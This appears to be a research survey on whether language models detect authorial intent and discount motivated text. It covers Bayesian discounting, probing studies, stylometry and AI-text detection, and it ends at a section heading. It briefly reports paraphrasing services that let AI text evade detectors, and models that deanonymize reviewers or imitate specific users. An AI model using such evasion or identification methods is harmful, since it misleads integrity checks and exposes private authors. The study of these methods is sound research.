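# Do language models learn differently from text whose authorial intent they can detect?

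## What it would mean for intent to change learning

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote to inform, sell something, win an argument or promote a government's position. A text's *authorial intent* is what its writer was trying to achieve. Human readers constantly guess at it, and researchers have only begun to ask whether similar guesses by a model affect what it learns from its training text.

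Suppose two web pages state that a certain water filter removes lead. One is an independent review by someone who bought and tested the filter, and the other is an advertisement paid for by the manufacturer. A reader learns something about the filter from the review, but learns mainly from the advertisement that the manufacturer wants to sell filters, which the reader already knew. *Discounting* means giving a claim less weight because of its source's motive or unreliability. A model trained on both pages could in principle discount the advertisement, learning the fact about lead from the review and only how advertisements sound from the advertisement. It could also absorb the claim equally from both.

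Text written to sell something is a fair part of what models train on. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned sample of 200 billion tokens of web text by format. Product pages made up 11.5% of it, press releases and other organizational news 3.4%, and spam and short advertisements 2.2%. User reviews made up 1.9%. Two quality filters, which select the pages most worth training on, cut the share of product pages to 4.1% and 2.8%, but they also cut the share of user reviews, to 0.2% and 1.2%.

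### How a model learns from text

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, the developer runs real documents through the model and calculates a loss at each position, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.15 bits, and a probability of 0.3 gives a loss of 1.74 bits. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have made the loss smaller.

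Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, gives a figure of about 22 trillion pretraining tokens for the smaller models. Finetuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Companies use it to turn a model that only continues documents into an assistant, and experimenters use it to teach a model particular facts or habits and study the effects.

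A model can also process a text without training on it. When a user pastes the filter advertisement into a prompt, the model's weights don't change, and the advertisement affects the answer only while it remains in the prompt. Training on the advertisement changes the weights, so it can change the model's answers to people who never saw the advertisement.

The training loss measures how well a model predicts the next token in a document, whether or not the document is true. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) showed that models trained this way can repeat common misconceptions, using 817 questions that invite them. The best model of the time answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if the false answers came from the training text.

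Krestnikov (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, training small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (weights) gave it 59%, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the false solutions being slightly shorter. Models did prefer the correct solution to one false rule of a different construction, for reasons that remain unclear. These are tiny models doing arithmetic, but the result is consistent with how the training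 loss works. It penalizes a model for text it fails to predict, and a false claim that an advertising campaign repeats across thousands of pages is very predictable.

### Why prediction rewards a guess about the author

A language model can lower its loss by working out who is writing. After a sentence about lead, an advertisement is likely to go on to a price, while a review is likely to describe a test method, so a model that can tell which one it is processing will predict the following text better.

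Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, calculated the size of this reward in a simple case. Each of their artificial documents makes two statements. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that infers from the first statement whether the document is reliable can predict the second one better, and when the number of possible answers is large, the average saving is

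H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

That is one bit if half the documents are unreliable, and about 0.08 bits if one in a hundred is. The saving exists only if falsehoods cluster by document. Ravfogel and colleagues found that in a set of annotated news articles, two statements from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods fell independently. In their artificial data, however, "true" means only "the usual answer for this subject", so a lie that enough documents repeat would count as true.

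The general version of this idea comes from *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022). On this account, every document begins with an agent who has beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be. The agent forms an intention to communicate something and produces the text to carry it out. A language model gets only the text. Andreas claims that, while predicting words, models sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text so far. Andreas also claims that these representations causally affect the model's predictions, much as a writer's intentions affect the writing.

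Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and lists ten propositions that its author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small neural network on them (a 512-dimensional LSTM, an older design than today's models) without indicating who wrote each one.

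The trained network's articles were mostly coherent individually. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author, close to the equal shares in the training data. Andreas also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a given piece of information from a network's internal activations. The probe identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the activations at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to its average state on A-type articles, it generated A-type propositions 89% of the time.

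So a network can learn to identify authors that nobody labelled, and its output can depend on which author it has identified. But the authors in this experiment differ in what they believe, not in what they want. The network also learned to reproduce all three types, and there is no sign that it learned less from the O-type authors because they contradicted themselves. Andreas points out that there is no reason to expect a model trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs to hold, as a whole, any belief about what they dispute.

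Andreas also discusses an earlier experiment by Radford and colleagues that comes closer to intent. They trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. One unit came to track whether the reviewer expressed a positive or negative attitude, and it predicted the ratings with 92% accuracy. Forcing the unit to an extreme value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network generated.

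More recently, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports evidence from a full-sized open model, OLMo-3, that directions in the activations corresponding to character traits exist within the first 0.22% of pretraining. But a writer's intent can change while their character stays the same. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and the same person can write an honest review one day and a paid one the next. Andreas is also cautious about how widely the account applies, because the known examples cover narrow slices of belief and intention, and some web text comes from automated processes with no communicative intention.

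### How far a motivated claim should move a reader

Bayes' rule provides a standard for judging how much a model should discount a claim. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) applies the rule to a listener who suspects that a speaker has an agenda. The listener's belief in a claim after hearing it is proportional to the prior belief multiplied by the probability that *this* speaker would say it if it were true. The listener must therefore also consider how likely the speaker would be to say it if it were false.

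Say a reader gives the claim about lead a probability of 0.3 before seeing either page. A sincere author asserts it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. After reading the sincere author, the reader's belief should be

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

A paid author asserts the claim with probability 0.9 whether it is true or not, so the reader's belief stays at 0.3. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives an example with the same structure, in which a scammer texts people for money whether or not anyone is in need. If the reader cannot tell which of the two authors wrote the page and considers them equally likely, the reader averages the two authors' probabilities, and the belief rises to 0.40.

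| Author | Asserts the claim if true | Asserts it if false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| Paid | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Unknown (50:50) | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

In the uncertain case, the reader also learns about the author. Paid authors make this claim more often than sincere ones, so the probability that the author was paid rises from 0.5 to about 0.70. Epistemologists are familiar with the idea of revising trust in a source together with belief in what it says. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) gives the example of a person who says that the Earth is flat. The listener should find a flat Earth very slightly more likely and the speaker less reliable.

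Discounting a claim in this sense is different from disbelieving it. The paid author leaves the reader's belief at 0.3, not zero, because paid claims are sometimes true. A model that rejected everything in advertisements would fail the standard, as would one that accepted everything. A second sincere review, if it is independent of the first, raises the belief from 0.63 to 0.87, while a thousand advertisements from this paid author leave it at 0.3. A learner that judged claims by how often they appear would wrongly raise its belief with each advertisement.

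A motivated claim can even reduce belief in what it asserts. In the model of Barnett and colleagues, persuasive speakers tend to present their best evidence, so weak evidence from such a speaker suggests that nothing stronger exists. If the maker of a working filter would normally print a laboratory result, an advertisement with only vague praise should lower the belief that the filter works to below 0.3. *Under the Influence* (2026) reviews research suggesting that people discount advice in roughly this Bayesian way.

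### Represented, used, learned from

Whether a model "notices" intent can mean several things, which call for different experiments:

- **Is intent represented?** Do the model's activations carry information about why someone wrote a text? A linear probe can test this.
- **Is it used in reading?** With the advertisement in the prompt, does the model give the claim less weight than it does with the review in the prompt?
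- **Does it alter training?** After training on the advertisement, and with no such page in the prompt, does the model answer differently from a copy that trained on the review?

A network can contain information that it does not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes controlled tests in which probes recovered, with high accuracy, properties that the network did not need for its task. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) points out that if a model uses a property, the property must be extractable from its activations, but the reverse does not hold. To show that a model uses a property, researchers have to intervene, for example by fixing the sentiment unit or erasing the information, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), Elazar and colleagues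 tried erasure and found that a probe's accuracy did not track how much a property mattered to the task. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) could decode one kind of communicative intent from all six models tested, but three of them failed to act on it by default.

A model's skill at interpreting text in its prompt also doesn't reliably carry over to what it learns from training on that text. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its prompt or through finetuning. One set paired fictional celebrities with descriptions, always with the name first, and the model had to find the name from the description. It scored near the maximum with the whole set in its prompt, but near zero after finetuning on it. The gap was smaller when the facts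 belonged to a larger coherent body of knowledge, and it mostly closed when the researchers added to the finetuning data inferences that a model had drawn from the facts in a prompt. "This is an advertisement, so the claim is weak evidence" is also an inference, and a model might draw it every time the page is in its prompt yet still learn just as much from the page in training.

Intent could still plausibly affect training. When a model trains on a token, the push on that token's score is proportional to one minus the probability the model already gave it. If the model recognizes an advertisement and gives praise a probability of 0.9, the push is 0.1. If it gave the same praise a probability of 0.3 in a review, the push would be 0.7. The model may also learn some of the content as a fact about what advertisements for this filter contain. But praise is easy to predict in an advertisement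 and the particular word "lead" is not, so the specific claim might get nearly the full push in both the advertisement and the review. Small pushes also add up over many copies. The arithmetic does not determine which effect is larger.

Training on motivated text could also change which kind of author a model imitates, even if it doesn't change whether the model believes the claim. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) finetuned the Alpaca model on true answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions. Its truthfulness on other, factually unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%, while finetuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. They conclude that the training had changed which kind of author the model imitated, though they concede that surface patterns could have helped, since "no" is often the right answer in that test. In *The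 Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to present-day assistants, proposing that training on a response makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. If so, training on an advertisement might make a model slightly more like a salesman without changing its belief about the filter.

### Stated and inferred intent

An experimenter can write "paid advertisement" at the top of a document or leave the model to infer the intent from the text. These are different tests because a label reveals the intent before the model reads the claim, whereas evidence in the text builds up gradually and may not be clear until after the claim. If a model predicts each token only from the text before it, a disclosure at the foot of a page cannot affect how well it predicted a claim further up.

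Labels can also make a model worse at inferring the labelled information from the text itself. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated artificial documents from 32 possible grammars and pretrained some models with labels identifying the grammar on half of the documents. The labels lowered the loss only when they were also present at test time. Given only the first five tokens of a document and no label, models trained with detailed labels could identify the grammar no better than chance. Models trained without labels did better, and they completed 81% of these short openings grammatically, while models trained with full labels completed none. With 25 tokens, the two groups performed about equally well. The grammars are far simpler than human motives, but the same risk applies to labels for intent.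 If advertisements are always labelled in training, a model has less reason to learn to recognize them from their text.

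## Telling who or what wrote a text

Identifying who wrote an unlabelled text is an older problem than identifying why they wrote it, and researchers can usually check the answer. It is also a sensible first test, because if models could not tell a person's writing from a machine's, or one novelist's from another's, there would be little reason to expect them to tell a sincere review from a paid one.

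### Stylometry

Stylometry identifies authors by measurable habits of style, above all by how often they use very common words such as "the", "of" and "but". *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) explains that stylometry prioritizes these words, whereas analyses of a text's topic normally discard them. Writers choose these words mostly without thinking, and the topic affects them less than it affects nouns.

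The classic measure is Burrows's Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002. The analyst picks the most frequent words in a collection, commonly between 50 and 500 of them according to *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026), and counts how often each text uses each word. Each count then becomes a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the text lies above or below the collection's average for that word. This step stops "the" from swamping everything else. Delta is the mean of the absolute differences between two texts' z-scores, in the definition that *Automatic Authorship Attribution in the Work of Tirso de Molina* (2023) gives:

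Δ = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(disputed text) − zᵢ(candidate)|

The candidate with the lowest Delta is the likeliest author. Here is a small example with three words and two candidates:

| Word | Disputed text | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| of | −0.6 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| but | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| **Delta** | | **0.23** | **1.17** |

Candidate A differs from the disputed text by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, which average 0.23. Candidate B differs by 1.5, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 1.17, so A is closer.

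Delta always selects a candidate, even when the real author is not among them. If a teacher suspects that a pupil bought an essay, the pupil is the only candidate, so Delta would select the pupil regardless. *Detecting Ghostwriters in High Schools* (2019) added other authors as decoys and accepted the essay only if the pupil was the closest match. A failed match suggests that somebody else wrote the essay, but word frequencies cannot show whether that was a parent or a paid ghostwriter.

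How well a language model predicts a text can replace word counts as evidence of who wrote it. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate small model (GPT-2) from scratch on each of eight authors' works. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. The method also supported R. P. Thompson's authorship of the fifteenth *Oz* book, which was first published under L. Frank Baum's name.

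### Detecting machine-written text

Most detectors of AI writing work in one of two ways. Some are trained classifiers, which are networks that a developer has finetuned on many examples of human and machine text to label new text. Others measure how predictable the text is to a language model, usually by calculating its perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average loss in bits per token. An average loss of 2 bits gives a perplexity of 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Models write by picking tokens to which they assign a high probability, so their text tends to have a lower perplexity than human text.

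Asking a general-purpose model who wrote a text used to work badly, and now works about as well as the best classifiers. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave 72 models one document at a time and asked who had written it. On a sample of 860 documents, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024 judged the prose correctly 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 from 2025 managed 75%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from November 2026 reached 94%. On a larger set, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, as did Pangram 4.1, a commercial classifier. Pangram wrongly flagged none of the 9,687 English documents by people, and Gemini flagged one. One of the authors works for Pangram's maker, but a smaller test in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) had similar results. Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, made no mistakes on 200 human texts from before 2022 and caught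 every AI text they received.

Mixed and disguised texts are harder to classify. When a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or revised the prose, the best models that Desai and colleagues tested classified the prose as AI-written only 77% to 81% of the time. Some of those misses are debatable, because the lightest edits in one of the datasets changed a median of 2% of the words. Detectors miss deliberately disguised text much more often. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested AI text that a commercial service, Undetectable AI, had paraphrased to pass as human. Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96% of it. The two detectors also flagged 14.9% and 8.9% of original scientific abstracts from 2023 to 2025, although some of those may contain AI writing. Detectors evidently respond to patterns that are common in machine text and that rewriting can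 remove.

People can have the same habits, particularly when they write to order. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested a detector of Russian machine text on kinds of writing absent from its training data. Among human-written texts, the detector wrongly flagged 4% of news, 6% of commercial text, 9% of prose and 31% of search-engine copy, which websites commission to rank higher in search results. Search-engine copy is a clear case of *commissioned text*, meaning text written because someone else paid for it or ordered it, whatever the writer believes. The purpose of this copy probably affects its style in a way that led the detector to flag it as machine-written.

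Recognizing machine text matters for training experiments too, since researchers often teach models invented facts through documents that another model wrote.

### Naming the model or the person

Desai and colleagues also asked models to name the source of a text, with no list of candidates and no web access. The AI texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models from 11 companies. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for almost every text from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, but for only 35% of texts from the other eight companies. It rarely named the exact version. For models released in 2026, it did so for just one of 1,792 texts, presumably because its training data contained little of their writing.

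Fable 5.2 and two other strong models wrongly attributed at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Anthropic's Claude. This fits Anthropic's reports that the Chinese models' developers had trained on Claude's output. If they did, the training passed on enough of Claude's style to mislead strong models.

Specialized systems are more accurate on unfamiliar versions of a model. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) built one that profiles how each source writes and compares a text with those profiles. It identified the source 74% of the time when both the type of text and the version of the model were new to it. Code reveals less about its source than prose does. In *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026), models judged whether a piece of code was their own and scored between 49% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%. When they chose between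 two solutions, their accuracy closely tracked how often their own solution was the longer one.

Language models can sometimes name a text's human author, though this should be much harder because there are millions of possible authors. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews and their authorship had never been public, so the model cannot have memorized the answers. It also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. Success depended heavily on how much the person had written online, ranging from 2% for users with no posts or comments in that forum over the past year to 69% for users with more than 500. Smaller open models do far worse. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) found them ineffective when given only a list of names, and better but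 still unreliable when given samples of each candidate's writing.

Some of this success comes from subject matter. In a set of public reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own papers, against 17% of the others. To test how much the topic alone reveals, Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 which researchers work on the problems in 34 recent research papers. It named one of the authors for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. The figure rose to 76% when it had the full text and was asked who wrote it. Another test gives more direct evidence that style matters. When the researchers had a model paraphrase private peer reviews to hide the writer's style but keep the content, the accuracy of two leading models fell from about 41% to about 15%.

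A model that can name the author of an unpublished review must have learned from its training data some link between that person's name and how they write and think. Models can also use such links to imitate people. Opus 5.5 wrote comments in the style of particular Reddit users when given only a username and a forum. Among users it called familiar and had already recognized from real comments, it attributed at least one of two imitations to the right person in 45% of cases. It did so for none of the users it didn't know. Models therefore learn how particular people write, but a model could do this and still believe every author equally.

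### Represented but misread

A model may also contain information about authorship that its answers do not reflect. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, directly compared this information with the answers in six open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma 3 in two sizes, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5. Each came in a base version, which was only pretrained, and a post-trained version, which was trained further as an assistant.

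The texts were German, and each set paired human writing with AI writing on the same subjects:

- 300 chat messages, cut to their first 25 words, of which students had written 61
- 103 segments of local newspaper articles, 38 of them by a journalist
- 238 summaries of textbook chapters, half from the books and half from ChatGPT

Laubrock asked each model whether a human or an AI had written the text and recorded the probability it gave each answer. Laubrock also tested whether a linear probe could distinguish human from AI text using the model's activations. Both results are reported as d′, a measure of sensitivity from psychology, defined as √2 · z(AUC), where z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The AUC is the share of pairs, each with one human text and one AI text, in which the AI text gets the higher "AI" score. The table converts the median d′ values back to AUC, so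 50% is chance, and anything lower means that the human text more often got the higher "AI" score.

| Texts | Word frequencies alone | Probe on activations | Base model's answer | Post-trained model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 89% | 83% | 44% | 31% |
| Newspaper segments | at least 99% | 97% | 51% | 44% |
| Textbook summaries | at least 99% | over 99% | 56% | 49% |

The probes were accurate on all three sets, even though the models' answers were poor. The information the probes used was shallow, since a classifier that only counted words did at least as well. It also varied with the type of text. A probe trained on the newspaper segments tended to rate human chat messages as more likely to be AI-written than the AI ones, so the models had no general marker for AI authorship.

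Post-training made the answers worse on average. With identical prompts, d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, by a mean of 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). The largest fall was in the bigger Gemma model, which ranked 88% of the textbook pairs correctly before post-training and 68% after. OLMo 2 improved slightly on the chat messages, and individual results varied with the prompt's wording. For models with released intermediate versions, most of the change appeared during supervised finetuning, which trains the model to imitate example conversations.

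Most of the post-trained models took long words, adjectives, nouns and low readability as signs of AI, but in these chat messages those features were signs of human writing. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and elaborate. Including 16 correctly labelled examples in the prompt usually helped, but the post-trained models still did worse than the base models.

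Base and post-trained models also differed in how they used a statement about how many of the texts were AI-written. Laubrock told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Changing the figure from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. The base models' log-odds rose by only 6% to 51% of that amount, while those of five of the six post-trained models rose by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. Part of the larger rise occurs because post-trained models give more extreme probabilities in general.

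Post-training does not always damage this link between what a model represents and what it answers. Laubrock also tested negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated the true ones from the false ones perfectly in every base model, but the Apertus base model ranked only about 27% of the pairs correctly. After supervised finetuning, it ranked all of them correctly. A search of OLMo 2's finetuning data turned up 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text.

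That difference suggested that the training examples determine how well a model uses what it represents. Laubrock tested this by finetuning the OLMo 2 base model. Every run used the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. One run added 1,994 judgments of German news texts with correct human or AI labels, and another added the same judgments with random labels. With correct labels, the model ranked 94% of the newspaper pairs and 84% of the textbook pairs correctly, compared with 48% and 51% with random labels. On the chat messages, it scored 34% with correct labels and 44% with random labels. The model trained on correct labels had learned to apply the signs of AI authorship in news to chat, where they indicate the wrong author.

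A model can represent a fact about a text's origin, fail to report it, and learn to report it from a couple of thousand examples. It is unclear how far this applies to the largest models. The commercial models in Laubrock's pilot work also did poorly on the chat messages. GPT-5.4 identified at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. The newer models that Desai and colleagues tested did much better, but the documents averaged 751 words and the models were prompted to give evidence before their verdict.

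### Where the information arises

Laubrock also swapped activations between the base and finetuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus while they judged the textbook summaries, to find where post-training had made the difference. Halfway through the network, swapping the activations at the words of the text changed nothing, but swapping them at the question and answer cue that followed transferred the whole difference between the versions. In the lower layers of Apertus, the activations at the text also contributed. So by the middle of the network, finetuning had mainly changed how the models used the text when processing the question.

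Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, found a similar gap between having information and using it. They studied small encoders, which turn a passage into numbers for comparison instead of generating text. The encoders were trained to recognize when two scholarly passages had the same authors. They had the same starting network, data and loss, and differed only in how they compared passages. One averaged each passage's tokens into a single vector before comparing them. Another compared passages token by token, and placed 49% of the right matches in its top 20 results, compared with 12% for the averaging model.

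Probes could not explain the gap, because they detected word length, punctuation and the frequency of common words about equally well at every layer of both models, and also in an off-the-shelf encoder not trained on authorship. Kulumba and colleagues then replaced the activations for a passage by the wrong authors with those for a passage by the right authors, one layer at a time, and checked at which layers this restored the correct ranking. It did so from about layer 10 in the averaging model and about layer 16 in the token-by-token model. Models seem to learn features of style mostly from pretraining, and the task determines where and how well they use them. The test covered only 148 sets of passages and one type of network.

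### The same writer with a different purpose

Laubrock's least conclusive experiment comes closest to testing for intent. It used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half written by guests and half by people hired online who had never stayed at the hotels. Probes ranked 96% to 98% of the review pairs correctly, compared with 50% to 73% for the models' answers. The base models judged mostly by whether a review was positive, and treated positive reviews as more trustworthy, although a reader wary of paid praise would not. Post-training removed most of this tendency in all but one of the models, but it did not make them good judges.

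The probes may not have found the intent to deceive. Crowd workers wrote all the fake reviews and guests wrote all the genuine ones, so the two groups differed in who they were and what they had seen, as well as in what they were trying to do. Word frequencies alone separated the fake reviews from the genuine ones about 96% of the time. A probe that had learned only how the two groups tend to write would score just as well.

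That shortcut doesn't work when the same person writes both kinds of review. A reviewer who praises one water filter sincerely and another for a fee is likely to use "the" and "but" in much the same way in both, and Burrows's Delta would correctly assign both reviews to that person. Any trace of the fee would have to be elsewhere, such as in a fault or test result that the review leaves out. To find out whether a model detects such traces, an experimenter has to keep the writer and subject fixed and change only the purpose.

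## Recognizing and discounting persuasion in a prompt

Few tests of whether models recognize persuasion isolate the writer's purpose in this way. Most use existing texts that people have labelled as propaganda or advertising, so a model's score depends partly on how well the labellers recognized persuasion.

### Labelled propaganda and advertising

One common test of propaganda detection comes from SemEval-2020, a research competition. Six trained annotators marked 8,981 passages in 536 news articles and assigned each to one of 14 techniques, such as loaded language, name-calling or appeal to fear. They worked independently at first, then settled their differences with an expert. *Unmasking Propaganda* (Creanga, Lihor and Dinu, 2026) reports their average agreement as 0.6 on the gamma measure, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. *ProBel* (2026), which uses 23 techniques, reports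 0.546 for Arabic texts and 0.535 for English ones. Some of this disagreement is only about where a passage begins or ends, a difficulty that *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026) also describes.

People find it easier to decide whether a whole article is propaganda than to identify the techniques it uses. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), people showed high agreement on whether each of 200 articles was propaganda. On individual techniques, agreement between people and a trained detector was 0.70 to 0.75 for loaded language but only 0.03 to 0.37 for doubt (questioning someone's credibility).

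*Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025) reports that showing annotators a model's suggestions cut labelling time from 152 to 41 seconds per tweet. The annotators' majority labels agreed closely with the model's, but the annotators had seen its suggestions, so their agreement is not an independent check on it. Even with this help, all three annotators chose the same detailed label for only 48% of tweets.

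Creanga and colleagues gave whole SemEval articles to a range of models and asked which of the 14 techniques were present. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) and recall (the share of the true labels that it finds). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, scoring 63.6 out of 100, with a precision of 54% and a recall of 78%. DeBERTa, a much smaller model, reached 63.2 after finetuning on the dataset. Gemini scored 94 on loaded language and 82 on name-calling, but only 18 on bandwagon appeals, which urge readers to follow the crowd. When asked to explain its choices, GPT-4.1 named far too many techniques, which raised its recall to 95% but lowered its precision to 37%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

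A propaganda technique is only indirect evidence of intent, because a sincere campaigner may use loaded language and a government may mislead readers in calm prose that leaves out the important facts.

Advertising labels concern the writer's motive more directly. For *CHASM*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,992 posts from the Chinese social media platform RedNote, and five students searched them for covert advertisements, defined as posts that promote a product for direct payment from the brand while disguised as ordinary content. The students found 612, along with 1,127 posts that mentioned products without any apparent intent to advertise.

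The students had no payment records, so they relied on signs such as purchase links, exaggerated praise and a focus on one brand. They may therefore have counted a sincere enthusiast who linked to a shop as an advertiser. Their initial agreement was 0.65 on Fleiss' kappa, another scale from chance (0) to perfect agreement (1). On test questions whose answers the researchers had agreed on beforehand, a single annotator was right 78% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94% when three annotators voted on the posts about products.

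Without further training, OpenAI's GPT-4o had the best F1 of the 15 models tested, at 0.60. It found 84% of the covert advertisements, but fewer than half of the posts it flagged were advertisements. Finetuning a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the dataset raised its F1 from 0.42 to 0.76. GPT-4o most often erred by flagging a post without enough evidence, while the finetuned model most often missed a clue, usually in the comments. The text of a post may not contain enough to identify the motive behind it.

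Some newer datasets use labels from models. In *ChildSafeAds Shared Task 2026* (2026), GPT-5.4 labelled the commercial content of YouTube videos aimed at children. A second OpenAI model gave the same product-type label in 94.4% of cases, but two models from one company could easily make the same mistakes. The organizers reviewed samples but did not measure agreement between people.

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by creating the advertisements themselves. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) describes a dataset of 11,303 answers from the AI search assistants Microsoft Copilot and YouChat, with synthetic advertisements inside the answers. In a later competition on a new version of the dataset, finetuned language models detected the advertisements better than simpler methods based on word frequencies. But this tests whether a model notices promotional text,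 and the advertisements have no human advertiser whose intent it could infer.

These categories can be narrow. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to rewrite sponsor messages from YouTube videos and gave it examples to follow. One example, "Smash that like button and don't forget to subscribe!", is labelled NO_SPONSOR. The YouTuber is clearly trying to persuade viewers and benefits if it works, but no sponsor paid for the message.

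### What a sender wants from a reply

Kwon's experiment on communicative intent keeps most of the text fixed. Kwon wrote pairs of messages in which someone shares a thing they have made. The messages in a pair open differently but end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one opening the sender mentions being proud of the work and wants recognition, and in the other the sender asks for blunt criticism. Kwon trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the point where it would begin its reply.

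Each intent had eight phrasings, and Kwon always tested the probe on phrasings left out of its training data. A classifier that used only word counts scored 0.48, no better than chance. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored 0.74 at layer 6 and 1.00 at layer 24. It also reached 1.00 in five other models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, and scored 0.99 in the base versions of two of the models. Pretraining alone therefore seems enough for a model to represent this kind of intent.

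In the openings, the sender states fairly directly what they want, and one opening contains a request. To check that the probe was not just detecting the request, Kwon wrote a version in which both messages contained one, and the probe still scored between 0.90 and 1.00. In a harder version, the sender only implied what they wanted, by mentioning that the object was a birthday present for their mother or was going into a portfolio. The probe scored 0.87 to 0.95, but word counts alone reached 0.65, partly because the birthday messages used warmer language. A probe trained on warm messages and tested on neutral ones scored 0.63 in one model and 0.83 in another, so the evidence is weaker for implied intent than for stated intent.

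The three models that often ignored this intent in their replies met a wish for recognition only 57% to 65% of the time, and otherwise gave unrequested feedback. The rate for the other three was 82% to 93%. When Kwon added a direction from a probe to the activations of the first three, their rate rose to between 85% and 98%.

But the experiment tests whether a model can identify what a sender wants from a reply, and these senders have no reason to hide it. A model could distinguish the two wishes perfectly and still not recognize a paid reviewer, who wants the reader to believe something and may hide why.

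### How a speaker's interests should affect a listener

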